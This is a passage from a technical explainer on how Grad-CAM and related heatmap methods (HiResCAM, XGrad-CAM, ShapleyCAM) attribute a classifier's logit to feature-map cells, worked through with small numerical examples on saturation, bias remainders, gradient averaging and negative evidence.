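Zero is harder to defend as a baseline when the layer doesn't end in a ReLU. Among the networks Cai tested, EfficientNet's layer before pooling ends in a smooth activation function, and the Swin transformers' ends in a normalisation step. Both can output negative values, so zero may be an ordinary value in the middle of the range. Even after a ReLU, an all-zero layer is an unusual input for the head. The logit there, y(0), depends only on the head's biases and need not be zero, so the change to be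 explained is y − y(0) rather than y.

For images, the 2020 paper instead recommends a baseline that is about equally far from every pixel's value, so that bright pixels don't gain an advantage. The simplest version shifts all values by a constant, although Deng and colleagues concede that this usually doesn't change the model's output. In Grad-CAM, such a baseline would make the heatmap uniform, because if A − r equals a constant c everywhere, each cell of map k contributes α_k c. All the spatial detail in a Grad-CAM map comes from differences in how far the activations are from the baseline, which the 2020 paper regards as a bias in pixel attribution.

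### Saturation

A head can also depend on an activation when the output's slope with respect to it is zero. Let y = min(a, 1), so the output rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At a = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient × activation assigns zero to a, even though setting a to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Using the slope at the baseline also gives the wrong answer, because the slope at zero is 1 and the first-order term is 1 × 2 = 2, twice the output. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the output.

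Occlusion also fails when several features jointly saturate the output. Suppose y = min(a + b, 1), and both activations equal 1. They might be two channels that each detect a dog's ear, where one ear is enough for the head to output 1. Both slopes are zero, and removing either activation alone changes nothing, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. The pair's Harsanyi dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each feature has an independent effect of 1, and the interaction effect is negative because the second ear adds nothing to the first. The Shapley value gives each feature ½.

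If the head saturates for a channel at every cell, the channel's weight is zero and it disappears from the Grad-CAM map, however strongly it responds. Using the logit avoids the saturation that a softmax causes when a probability is close to 1, but the head's layers can still saturate.

### ReLU heads and the bias remainder

Many of the heads to which people apply Grad-CAM consist of linear layers, ReLUs and pooling. For such heads, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, proved an exact formula for the logit:

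y = Σ_k Σ_ij (∂y/∂A^k_ij) A^k_ij + ε

The double sum is the total of the gradient-times-activation map. The remainder is

ε = Σ_u (∂y/∂u) b_u

where u runs over the units of the head and b_u is the bias of unit u.

The proof works one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their slopes, plus a bias. A ReLU either passes its input on with a slope of 1 or outputs 0 with a slope of 0, so its output is its slope times its input, with no bias. Max pooling copies one of its inputs, and average pooling is linear. Starting from the logit, one can rewrite each unit in terms of its inputs until only the chosen layer's activations and the accumulated biases remain.

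The remainder ε changes from image to image because a bias contributes only when its unit can affect the logit. For non-negative a, the saturating function min(a, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which is a small ReLU network with two biases of 1. At a = 0.5 the hidden unit is on and the two biases cancel, so the gradient term is 1 × 0.5 and ε is 0. At a = 2 the hidden unit is off, so the gradient term is 0 and ε is 1. The formula is still exact, but the whole output is now in the remainder, which heatmaps don't show.

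As long as the same units stay on, the head is exactly linear. ε is the output that the image's own linear piece would have if we extended it to zero activations, while the head's real output there is y(0). The gradient-times-activation terms therefore miss the change y − y(0) by

missing total = ε − y(0)

This difference can be nonzero only if some unit switches on or off along the way. Suppose we scale all the activations by a factor t that grows from 0 to 1, and let Δ_m be the jump in dy/dt at a switch that occurs at t = t_m. Integrating by parts gives

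missing total = −Σ_m t_m Δ_m

For min(a, 1) at a = 2, the rate dy/dt falls from 2 to 0 at t = ½, so the missing total is −½ × (−2) = 1. The missing effects thus come from the kinks between zero and the image.

A ReLU head can count joint effects repeatedly as well, even though it never multiplies activations together. The function

3 × book + 2 × ReLU(desk + lamp + book − 2)

agrees with the study-room score for all eight combinations of present and absent objects. With everything present, the unit is on, the slopes are again 5, 2 and 2, and the terms again add up to 9. The remainder is 2 × (−2) = −4, which restores the output of 5.

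In the product version, the second- and third-order Taylor terms around the image correct the overcounting. In the ReLU version, the image lies inside a linear piece, so every derivative above the first is zero there. The same holds for any ReLU head except exactly at a kink. Adding higher-order terms to the expansion therefore leaves the tangent unchanged and cannot recover the missing effects.

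Replacing the ReLU with a softplus, a smooth function, as Deng and colleagues suggest, only partly solves this problem. For example, the softplus ln(1 + e^(10x))/10 closely matches the ReLU, but its second derivative falls from 2.5 at x = 0 to about 0.0005 at x = 1. A unit whose input is far from zero therefore contributes almost no second-order term, even if it would switch off before the activations reached zero. The 2023 numerical tests don't cover this problem because they used only sigmoid networks. Deng and colleagues excluded ReLU networks because they thought the discontinuous gradients might cause a large measurement error.

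Joint effects can be large even when the remainder is small. For example, y = ReLU(a − b) has no biases, so at a = 3 and b = 1 the gradient-times-activation terms, 3 and −1, add up exactly to the output of 2. But b has no effect on its own, since ReLU(0 − 1) is 0. Its −1 is entirely an interaction effect, because b can lower the output only when a is present. The straight path from zero to the image does not cross the ReLU's kink, but removing a alone switches the unit off.

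### How much is missing in VGG-16

For several methods, Fu and colleagues measured the average gap between the logit and the total of the map before its final ReLU, as a share of the logit. They used the last spatial layer of VGG-16, the ImageNet validation images, and the class that the network ranked first. Three of their results bear on the Taylor derivation.

| Terms in the total | Average gap |
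|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 5.1% |
| Drop in the logit when each feature map is removed in turn | 14.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.3% |

Fu and colleagues' variant, XGrad-CAM, weights the average of a map's derivatives by the activations instead of using a plain average. Each channel's total contribution is the same as in the gradient-times-activation map, but it is spread differently over the cells. XGrad-CAM's gap of 5.1% is therefore the average size of the bias remainder. Using 1,000 images, Fu and colleagues also found small average remainders in the last spatial layers of five networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-101.

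The terms of a Grad-CAM map add up to the linear stand-in's output, so Grad-CAM's 30.3% gap is the stand-in's error. Using the individual derivatives instead of their averages gives a sum within about 5% of the logit on average, so most of the stand-in's error on VGG-16 must come from the averaging. This error is substantial for a function meant to represent the head, but results from one network can't establish how large it is in general.

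The middle row gives direct evidence of joint effects between channels. If channels acted independently and the logit were zero with all of them removed, the separate drops would add up to the logit. The 14.5% gap must come from overcounted or redundant effects, or from a nonzero y(0). Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this total, so the gap doesn't measure the size of individual interactions.

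Fu and colleagues compared the total of each channel's map with the drop in the logit when that channel was removed. The average error, in logit units, was 0.008 for XGrad-CAM and 0.030 for Grad-CAM. These errors are substantial relative to a single channel's contribution, which would be only about 0.04 if a logit of 20 were spread evenly over the 512 channels VGG-16 has at this layer. Removing one channel of 512 is also a small step, so it tests the slopes much less severely than removing an object's whole region would.

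### Deriving ShapleyCAM's correction

Cai's ShapleyCAM tries to recover joint effects by adding second-order terms to the cooperative game in which the cells are players. Let x_j be the vector that holds the activations of all channels at cell j and zeros elsewhere, and let X be the sum of these vectors. Let G be the gradient of the output at X, and H the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives there. If M is the sum of the vectors of the missing cells, the second-order approximation to the output is

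U ≈ U(X) − G·M + ½ MᵀHM

Now add cell j to a group from which it was missing. The vector M becomes M − x_j, so the output changes by

G·x_j − MᵀHx_j + ½ x_jᵀHx_j

Before this step, M contained x_j itself and the other missing cells. Separating them gives

G·x_j − ½ x_jᵀHx_j − Σ_i x_iᵀHx_j

where i runs over the other missing cells. Any other cell i joins after cell j in half of all possible orders, so it is missing half of the time. Averaging over the orders gives the Shapley value

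φ_j = G·x_j − ½ x_jᵀHx_j − ½ Σ_{i≠j} x_iᵀHx_j = G·x_j − ½ XᵀHx_j

Cai reaches the same formula by summing over group sizes. The correction replaces the gradient G with G − ½ HX. ShapleyCAM averages these corrected derivatives over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with the ordinary ones. ShapleyCAM-H keeps a separate derivative for each cell, and of the two, only it displays the Shapley values of the approximated game in general.

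A full Hessian for the 100,352 activations in VGG-16's last convolutional layer would have about ten billion entries. But the formula uses only the product HX, which can be computed with one extra backward pass. Cai reports that ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to process 50,000 images with ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

We can check the formula on y = ab at a = 2 and b = 3, treating each variable as one player. The output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so gradient × input gives (6, 6), which sums to twice the output. Only the mixed second derivative is nonzero, and it equals 1, so HX is (3, 2) and the corrected slopes are (1.5, 1). Multiplying these by the inputs gives (3, 3), the exact Shapley values.

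The correction is exact only for functions up to second order. For a polynomial term of order n, it multiplies the contribution κ_i I by (3 − n)/2. This factor is correctly 1 for first-order terms and ½ for second-order terms, but it is 0 for third-order terms, and for fourth-order terms it is −½, which reverses the sign. In the study-room example, where the joint effect is of third order, the correction changes (5, 2, 2) to (3, 0, 0), removing the overcounting by discarding the joint effect.

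### Where the Hessian comes from in a ReLU network

In a ReLU head, the logit's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so if ShapleyCAM explained the logit, H would be zero and the map would be identical to Grad-CAM's. The correction has an effect only because Cai explains the logit plus the logarithm of the class probability, and the softmax used to compute that probability is curved.

The curvature has a simple form. Let p_k be the probability of class k, s_kj the gradient-times-activation value of cell j for the logit of class k, and L_k the total of these values over all cells. For a ReLU head, the correction to cell j is

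−½ XᵀHx_j = ½ [ Σ_k p_k L_k s_kj − (Σ_k p_k L_k)(Σ_k p_k s_kj) ]

The expression in brackets is a covariance across classes, weighted by class probability. It is large when the cell supports the same classes as the whole image and the network is undecided between classes with different totals. It does not account for units in the head that would switch on or off if cells were removed.

With two classes, where class 1 is the one explained and has probability p, the correction becomes

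½ p(1 − p)(L_1 − L_2)(s_1j − s_2j)

If the bias remainders are zero, L_1 − L_2 is the difference between the logits, ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.9, the correction is then about 0.10 × (s_1j − s_2j). The factor multiplying (s_1j − s_2j) never exceeds about 0.11 and is only 0.003 at p = 0.999, so the correction fades as the network approaches certainty.

This may explain why the measured gains are so small. On ResNet-18, with the layer before pooling, ShapleyCAM raised ADCC, a combined score for explanation quality out of 100, from Grad-CAM's 77.10 to 77.22. Cai credits such gains to the second-order approximation. But the logit at that layer is linear in the activations, so it has no joint effects to recover, and the correction can only reflect the softmax. VGG-16's fully connected layers contain kinks, so we might expect a larger gain there if the correction captured their joint effects, but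 the score rose by a similar amount, from 78.14 to 78.25.

Swin transformers have curvature in their later layers, and the correction changed the scores much more when Cai chose a layer inside the last transformer block. On the smallest of the four models, the score rose from 28.99 to 40.63, but maps with random channel weights scored 46.54.

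## What averaging the gradient loses about location

The feature maps in the previous section's examples had only one cell each, so there was nothing to average. Real feature maps have many cells, and the derivatives can differ from cell to cell unless global average pooling comes directly after the chosen layer. Grad-CAM replaces each map's derivatives with their mean, which discards information about where the evidence is.

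### What the channel weight still measures

The channel weight is still, up to the constant factor Z, the exact rate at which the logit changes when every value in the map increases by the same small amount.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) arrange the derivatives in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per channel. They show that averaging projects each column onto the uniform vector, whose entries are all equal. The mean is therefore the best single-number summary of a map's derivatives in the least-squares sense, though a single number may not be enough.

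A heatmap is supposed to explain the change from the zero baseline to the image's activations, which is rarely even across cells. For example, a channel that detects dogs' ears may have high activations in a few cells and zeros elsewhere. Grad-CAM still weights that channel by the logit's response to an even change across all its cells.

### The loss at one cell and in the total

Let D^k_ij stand for the derivative ∂y/∂A^k_ij, and split it into the map's mean and the cell's deviation from that mean:

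D^k_ij = α_k + δ^k_ij

The gradient-times-activation map has the value Σ_k D^k_ij A^k_ij at each cell, while Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU has Σ_k α_k A^k_ij. Subtracting the second from the first gives the loss at the cell:

loss_ij = Σ_k δ^k_ij A^k_ij

A channel adds to this loss at locations where its activation is high and its derivative is far from the mean derivative over the map, and adds nothing where its activation is zero.

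To find the loss in the total, add up one channel's losses over all the cells. The deviations δ^k_ij of a map sum to zero, so subtracting the map's mean activation F^k from every activation leaves the result unchanged:

Σ_ij δ^k_ij A^k_ij = Σ_ij (D^k_ij − α_k)(A^k_ij − F^k) = Z Cov_k(D, A)

Cov_k(D, A) is the spatial covariance of the derivatives and activations in map k, meaning the average over cells of the product of their deviations. Over all channels,

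total loss = Z Σ_k Cov_k(D, A)

The covariance is positive when the logit is more sensitive to the cells where the map is more active. Grad-CAM then understates the channel's total contribution, and it overstates that contribution when the covariance is negative.

This identity explains why the two totals had opposite signs in the running example, −0.4 for the gradient-times-activation map and 1.2 for Grad-CAM. Map 1 has its only activation, a 4, in the cell with the lowest derivative, so its covariance is 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3. The covariance for map 2 is −0.3 − (−0.2) × 1 = −0.1. Multiplying the sum of the covariances by the four cells gives −1.6, which equals the gradient-times-activation total minus the Grad-CAM total.

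Fu and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16 also limit how large the covariance term can be. This term is the difference between the gradient-times-activation total and Grad-CAM's total. On average, the first total differed from the logit by 5.1% and the second by 30.3%, so the average size of the covariance term must be between 25.2% and 35.4% of the logit.

A small total loss does not guarantee accurate locations, because the losses at different cells can cancel. If all four activations of a map equal 1 and the derivatives are 2, 0, 0 and −1, the covariance is zero and Grad-CAM's total of 1 is correct. But Grad-CAM gives every cell 0.25, while the gradient-times-activation values are 2, 0, 0 and −1.

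### A two-by-two example

Suppose the chosen layer has one feature map of 2 × 2 cells, and the head is a single linear layer with one weight per cell and no bias. The activations are [[4, 1], [2, 3]] and the weights are [[2, 0], [0, −1]], so the logit is 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 5. This head has no curvature or joint effects, so each cell's true contribution is its weight times its activation, and setting the cell to zero changes the logit by exactly that amount.

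| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Head weight | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| True contribution | 8 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 7 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −3.75 | 2.5 |

The channel weight is (2 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.25. Grad-CAM therefore highlights two cells that the head doesn't use. The bottom right cell reaches 75% of the map's maximum, although removing it would raise the logit from 5 to 8. The final ReLU changes nothing because all four values are positive.

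Swapping the 4 and the 3 lowers the logit to 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. The stand-in doesn't capture this effect of position. Its output remains 2.5 because the mean activation is unchanged.

Choosing better channel weights would not fix the locations. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map must keep the relative magnitudes of the feature map. A positive weight also keeps the signs, while a negative weight flips them. With only one channel, any positive weight produces the same heatmap after normalising, which is just a picture of the feature map.

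Real layers have hundreds of channels, and the error at a cell is the sum of the errors from each channel. If the deviations δ^k_ij vary irregularly from channel to channel, many of these errors will cancel, and the combined map may be much better than this example suggests. They will not cancel if the head weights the same region more heavily in many channels.

Averaging can also distort the balance between channels, which matters most for small objects. Take two channels of 14 × 14 cells. The first has an activation of 5 in the four cells covering a small lesion in a medical scan, and a derivative of 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. The second has an activation of 5 in four background cells and a derivative of 0.1 everywhere. All other activations are zero. Each lesion cell contributes 5 × 1 = 5, and each background cell contributes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But averaging reduces the first channel's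 weight to 4/196, so Grad-CAM gives each lesion cell about 0.10 and each background cell 0.5. The background cells appear five times as bright as the lesion cells, although they contribute a tenth as much. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues doubt the average for small targets because of this kind of dilution.

### Why derivatives differ within a map

In a head that begins with a fully connected layer, every position has its own learned weights, so the network can learn that a feature counts for more in the centre of the image than in a corner. This preference holds for every image.

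In VGG-16, max pooling also makes the derivatives vary within each map. Between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, a pooling step divides each map into blocks of 2 × 2 cells and passes on only the largest activation in each block, so at least three quarters of the derivatives in every map are zero. Grad-CAM still credits the other active cells, even though removing any one of them would leave the logit unchanged. This error is fairly harmless, because each of these cells is next to the largest one in its block, and the second-largest activation would be passed on if the largest were removed.

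When the head consists of convolutions and global average pooling, as it does at the earlier layers of a ResNet, most of the variation in the derivatives within a map must come from which ReLUs are on for the image. A convolutional filter has the same weights at every position, so without ReLUs the derivatives would be equal, apart from effects at the borders and from filters that skip positions. Unlike variation that comes from the fixed weights of a fully connected layer, this variation can change when the activations change.

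### Credit for unrelated cells

Deng and colleagues judge Grad-CAM by the stand-in, so they can say that it credits no unrelated variable. In the 2 × 2 example, the stand-in has a slope of 0.25 at every cell, so the top right cell's 0.25 is its own Taylor term, but in the real head that cell's term is zero.

We can trace where the 0.25 comes from by using the paper's own scheme of fractions. All the effects in this head are independent effects. If cell q has derivative D_q and activation A_q, its effect is ψ(q) = D_q A_q. Grad-CAM's value for cell p is then

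α A_p = (1/Z) Σ_q D_q A_p = Σ_q [A_p / (Z A_q)] ψ(q)

so cell p receives the fraction A_p/(Z A_q) of the effect of cell q. The top right cell gets 1/16 of the top left cell's 8, which is 0.5, and 1/12 of the bottom right cell's −3, which is −0.25. Together these make up its 0.25. The principle against unrelated allocation requires both fractions to be zero.

The fractions also violate complete allocation, the principle that the fractions of each effect must sum to 1. Here they sum to F/A_q, where F is the mean activation, 2.5, so Grad-CAM distributes 62.5% of the top left cell's effect and about 83% of the bottom right cell's.

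For this linear head, all three of the paper's grades for Grad-CAM are reversed. First-order terms account for the head's whole output, so leaving out higher-order terms causes no approximation error. The error comes entirely from how Grad-CAM allocates that output across locations.

### HiResCAM

HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping) omits the average. Draelos and Carin define it as

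H = Σ_k (∂y/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

where ⊙ multiplies two grids cell by cell. The usual ReLU, normalising and upsampling follow. The map has the same number of cells as Grad-CAM's, so "high-resolution" refers to the separate derivative for each cell. In the 2 × 2 example it gives 8, 0, 0 and −3, the true contributions.

Draelos and Carin prove that this holds for every head that consists of one fully connected layer. Let v^k_ij be the layer's weight for cell (i, j) of map k, and b its bias. The logit is

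y = Σ_k Σ_ij v^k_ij A^k_ij + b

The derivative of the logit y with respect to A^k_ij is v^k_ij for every image. HiResCAM's value at cell (i, j) is therefore Σ_k v^k_ij A^k_ij, which is exactly the part of the logit's sum that involves that cell. Adding up the map gives y − b, and setting all the activations at one cell to zero lowers the logit by that cell's value. A positive cell therefore raised the logit. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this, because it weights each channel by the mean of v^k_ij over all positions in the map.

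The guarantee adds something to Grad-CAM only for a fairly narrow set of networks. Draelos and Carin say many modern networks end in one fully connected layer, but the families they list as examples of CAM's design, including ResNets and DenseNets, put global average pooling before that layer. In these networks, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer, so Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling to compare the methods.

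Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM offers a guarantee for networks with deeper heads, such as VGG-16 with its three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that could guarantee class-specific explanations for an arbitrary network. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing the network to suit the explanation method, using either CAM's architecture or a single fully connected layer with HiResCAM.

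HiResCAM can fail when the head is nonlinear. Suppose one feature map has two cells with activations a = 2 and b = 1, and the logit is y = min(a, 1) + b. The logit is then 2, and setting either cell to zero lowers it by 1. The derivatives are 0 and 1 because the first term has saturated, so HiResCAM assigns 0 to the first cell and 1 to the second. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get a channel weight of 0.5, which gives the cells 1 and 0.5. Averaging improves this map overall because it corrects the first cell's value, although it halves the second cell's, which HiResCAM had right.

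HiResCAM has this weakness because it is gradient × input applied to a layer of activations instead of pixels. It therefore has the same problems with saturation and repeated counting of joint effects that the previous section described. Deng and colleagues say that Grad-CAM differs from gradient × input mainly in the layer it explains, but that description fits HiResCAM better, since Grad-CAM also averages the derivatives.

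The choice of layer still matters in practice. At the pixel level, the "head" is the whole network, and its gradients vary so erratically that Draelos and Carin compare the resulting maps to white noise. They add that HiResCAM avoids multiplying by the raw image. They blame that multiplication for the failure of gradient × input in an earlier test, where the method produced convincing explanations even from networks with random parameters.

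### XGrad-CAM

XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel but chooses it differently. Fu and colleagues start from two axioms for a map with channel weights β_k.

- Conservation: the map's values should add up to the logit, so y = Σ_k β_k Σ_ij A^k_ij.
- Sensitivity: each channel's total should equal the drop in the logit when that feature map is set to zero, so y − y_(−k) = β_k Σ_ij A^k_ij, where y_(−k) is the logit without map k.

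In general, no set of weights satisfies both axioms, because sensitivity alone fixes every weight, and conservation then holds only if the separate drops happen to add up to the logit. Fu and colleagues therefore look for weights that minimise the sum of the absolute errors in all these equations.

For a ReLU head, they substitute the exact formula that expresses the logit as the gradient-times-activation total plus a bias remainder. Two kinds of terms then stand in the way of a simple solution. One is the bias remainder. The other arises because removing a map can change the slopes of the remaining maps, as well as the remainder itself. Fu and colleagues found both to be small on average in the last spatial layers of five networks, and dropped them. What is left of every equation holds if

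β_k Σ_ij A^k_ij = Σ_ij D^k_ij A^k_ij

which gives

β_k = Σ_ij D^k_ij A^k_ij / Σ_ij A^k_ij

This is an average of the derivatives in which each cell counts in proportion to its activation. In terms of the covariance,

β_k = α_k + Cov_k(D, A) / F^k

XGrad-CAM thus adds back exactly what Grad-CAM lost from each channel's total, but spreads it over the cells in proportion to their activations.

In the 2 × 2 example the weight is (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5, twice Grad-CAM's. The map becomes 2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which adds up to the correct 5. But every value has doubled, so normalising produces the same heatmap, with the harmful cell still at 75% of the maximum. Measuring the channel's effect by removing the whole map also leads to this heatmap, since the logit drops by 5 and dividing that by the total activation of 10 again gives a weight of 0.5.

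In the lesion example, XGrad-CAM fully corrects the error. The first channel is active only where its derivative is 1, so its weight rises from 4/196 to 1, while the second channel's weight stays at 0.1. The lesion cells now receive 5 and the background cells 0.5. Although XGrad-CAM can correct the balance between channels, it cannot distinguish between two active cells in the same map that affect the logit differently.

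XGrad-CAM's formula depends on non-negative activations. If a map contains 3 and −2.9, with derivatives of 1 and 0.5, the weight is (3 − 1.45)/0.1 = 15.5, far larger than either derivative. This instability may explain why XGrad-CAM scored well below Grad-CAM on several networks in Cai's tests when the chosen layer came before the ReLU.

### The case for averaging

Cai defended averaging because individual gradients can be noisy or close to zero, and Fu and colleagues accept that gradient-based maps can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Backpropagation computes derivatives exactly, so "noise" here must mean that the derivative at the image's activations poorly predicts the effect of a larger change, as in the saturation example above.

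A simple statistical model shows when averaging would help. Suppose that each cell of a map has a true slope, the one that correctly predicts the effect of removing its activation, and that these slopes vary between cells with variance τ². The derivative at each cell equals its true slope plus independent noise with variance σ². Using the cell's own derivative gives an expected squared error of σ². Using the mean of all Z derivatives gives

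τ²(1 − 1/Z) + σ²/Z

The second error is smaller exactly when σ² is greater than τ², so averaging helps if the noise varies more than the true slopes do. In a map of 14 × 14 cells, averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 14, though the reduction would be smaller if neighbouring cells had similar noise.

With a single linear layer, the derivative is the true slope, so σ² is zero and averaging can only do harm. In a head with many ReLUs, σ² could be large, so the argument for averaging is strongest for the deep heads that HiResCAM's proof does not cover. Cai doesn't estimate either variance, so the claim that the noise dominates remains a conjecture. Averaging also helps with gradients close to zero only when some cells keep a useful slope, because if all the derivatives in a map shrink together, so does their mean.

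Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues disagree, arguing that the variation within a map is information about relevance, not noise. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, uses a singular value decomposition to split the matrix of derivatives into a sum of patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern is one spatial layout shared by all the channels, with a different strength for each channel. The method keeps only the largest patterns, so it still discards some of the variation. It then multiplies the resulting grid of derivatives by the activations, cell by cell.

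In the same framework, Grad-CAM keeps one pattern, whose spatial layout is always uniform. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use a set of weights to predict the first-order change in the score when the activations change. They prove an upper limit on the prediction error that is proportional to the distance between the weights and the true derivatives. For Grad-CAM this distance is never smaller than for the best single pattern, and the two are equal only if the uniform layout is a dominant pattern.

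By that measure, however, HiResCAM has no error, because it uses every derivative unchanged. The proof therefore supports dropping the uniform layout, but not discarding the smaller patterns. Discarding them makes sense if they are mostly noise, which is a milder version of Cai's argument. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report better localisation than HiResCAM, but their method also combines several layers, and localisation is not a test of faithfulness.

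How much averaging the gradient changes the heatmap depends on the network and the layer. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applies both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to images made from malware files and describes their heatmaps for two representative samples as strikingly similar. According to the paper, the differences should be larger at intermediate layers because their grids are finer. Intermediate layers also have more layers after them, so the derivatives can differ across positions within a map even if the network ends in global average pooling.

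## Negative evidence and rival classes

Averaging the gradient can reverse the sign of the evidence as well as misplace it. For example, suppose another linear head with no bias applies weights [[2, 0], [0, −3]] to a single 2 × 2 feature map with activations [[6, 1], [2, 3]]. The top left cell adds 12 to the logit and the bottom right cell subtracts 9, so the logit is 3.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
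|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Head weight | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| True contribution | 12 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM before the ReLU | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −3 |
| Grad-CAM after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The channel weight is (2 + 0 + 0 − 3)/4 = −0.25. Because the activations are positive, this negative weight makes every cell negative, and the ReLU then sets the whole map to zero, even though the class has a positive logit and one cell strongly supports it. Before the ReLU, the terms add up to −3, while the logit is +3.

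The weight of −0.25 is correct for a uniform change, but this image's largest activation is where the head's weight is positive. In the notation of the previous section, a channel's true total is Z(α_k F^k + Cov_k), and Grad-CAM keeps only the first term. Its result has the wrong sign when the covariance has the opposite sign to that term and a larger magnitude, as it does here, where α_k F^k is −0.75 and the covariance is 1.5.

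Leaving out the ReLU would not fix the map. Rescaling the raw values to run from 0 to 1 would make the top right cell the brightest, because its value of −0.25 is the highest of the four, and the top left cell the darkest. XGrad-CAM, which weights the gradient average by the activations, gives the channel a weight with the correct sign, 3/12 = 0.25, but still shows the harmful bottom right cell at half of the maximum brightness.

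In a layer with hundreds of channels, one channel with the wrong sign rarely blanks the map, but Grad-CAM subtracts its activations from the cells where they support the class. In Fu and colleagues' totals for VGG-16, the covariance term averages about a quarter to a third of the logit, so the whole total is probably rarely reversed in that network. These totals don't show how many individual channels have the wrong sign.

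### What the ReLU and normalising remove

Even when every term has the correct sign, the displayed map omits the negative ones. Suppose that a network of CAM's design has no bias and that its raw map has two regions, whose values add up to the logit. Three images could give these results:

| Raw map | Logit | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5 | 1, 0 |
| 5, −4 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.05, −4 | −3.95 | 1, 0 |

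The heatmaps are identical, although the evidence nearly cancels out in the second image and is overwhelmingly against the class in the third. The ReLU removes the −4, and normalising removes the difference between 5 and 0.05.

Some cancellation also happens when Grad-CAM sums the channels, before it applies the ReLU. If one channel contributes 5 to a cell and another contributes −4.9, the cell has a value of 0.1. That is the correct net contribution, but the cell looks the same as one where every channel contributed almost nothing.

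Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that negative cells belong to other categories. This fits a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the dog may lower the "cat" logit. It fits less well when a negative cell covers background or a part of the object that is unusual for its class. In those cases, the ReLU hides a reason to doubt the prediction.

An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that the absolute values in a Grad-CAM map carry information. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the chosen class. They made maps for a network's top five predictions and added the option of rejecting a class if the map's maximum fell below a threshold, counting correct rejections as hits. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method. The threshold has to be applied before normalising, since every nonblank map has a maximum of 1 afterwards.

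Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, but VGG-16 now gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" to about 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals, which they present as robustness to adversarial noise. This robustness helps in locating objects, but it also means that a clear, well-placed heatmap can appear for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

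### The counterfactual map

Grad-CAM has a companion that displays the negative evidence. To make what Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation, one reverses the sign of the gradient and otherwise follows the usual procedure:

L⁻ = ReLU(−Σ_k α_k A^k)

The counterfactual map contains the values that the ordinary ReLU discards, with their signs flipped, so subtracting it from the ordinary map restores the raw one, provided neither has been normalised. In the running example, the raw map was 2, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, so the counterfactual map is 0.4 in both bottom cells. Normalising raises those cells to 1 and lowers the 2 in the ordinary map to 1. Side by side, the two heatmaps would make the evidence for and against the class look equally strong. Showing the raw map with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones, on a common scale, avoids this.

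Selvaraju and colleagues say that removing what the counterfactual map highlights would make the network more confident in the class. This holds on a network of CAM's design, where removing a negative cell raises the logit. However, every sign error in the channel weights carries over to the counterfactual map. In the 2 × 2 example above, the map is 1.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so its brightest cell is the top left one, but removing that cell would lower the logit from 3 to −9.

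### Negative activations

The original procedure uses feature maps that have passed through a ReLU, so a cell can be bright only if some channel has a positive weight. This does not hold for EfficientNet and the Swin transformers, whose final activations can be negative. EfficientNet's activation function, SiLU, goes no lower than about −0.28, but the Swin transformers' layer normalisation can produce values far below that.

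An activation of −2 with a channel weight of −0.5 contributes 1, as much as an activation of 2 with a weight of 0.5. This is correct for a linear head and a zero baseline, because setting the activation to zero would lower the logit by 1. But a viewer will probably think the bright cell means the network detected a feature of the class there, when the channel's response was unusually low.

Choosing a layer just before a ReLU causes a worse error. This is easy to do by accident because, as Cai points out, a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and pooling. Suppose that a convolutional filter outputs 3 in one cell and −4 in another, and that the head applies a ReLU and subtracts both results from the logit. The logit is −3. The derivatives are −1 and 0, since the ReLU blocks the second cell, so the channel weight is their average, −0.5. Grad-CAM's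 values are therefore −1.5 and 2. After the final ReLU, only the second cell is bright, although setting it to zero would not change the logit. Averaging gave that cell a negative weight, which its negative activation turned into apparent support. Multiplying each activation by its own cell's derivative gives the correct values, −3 and 0.

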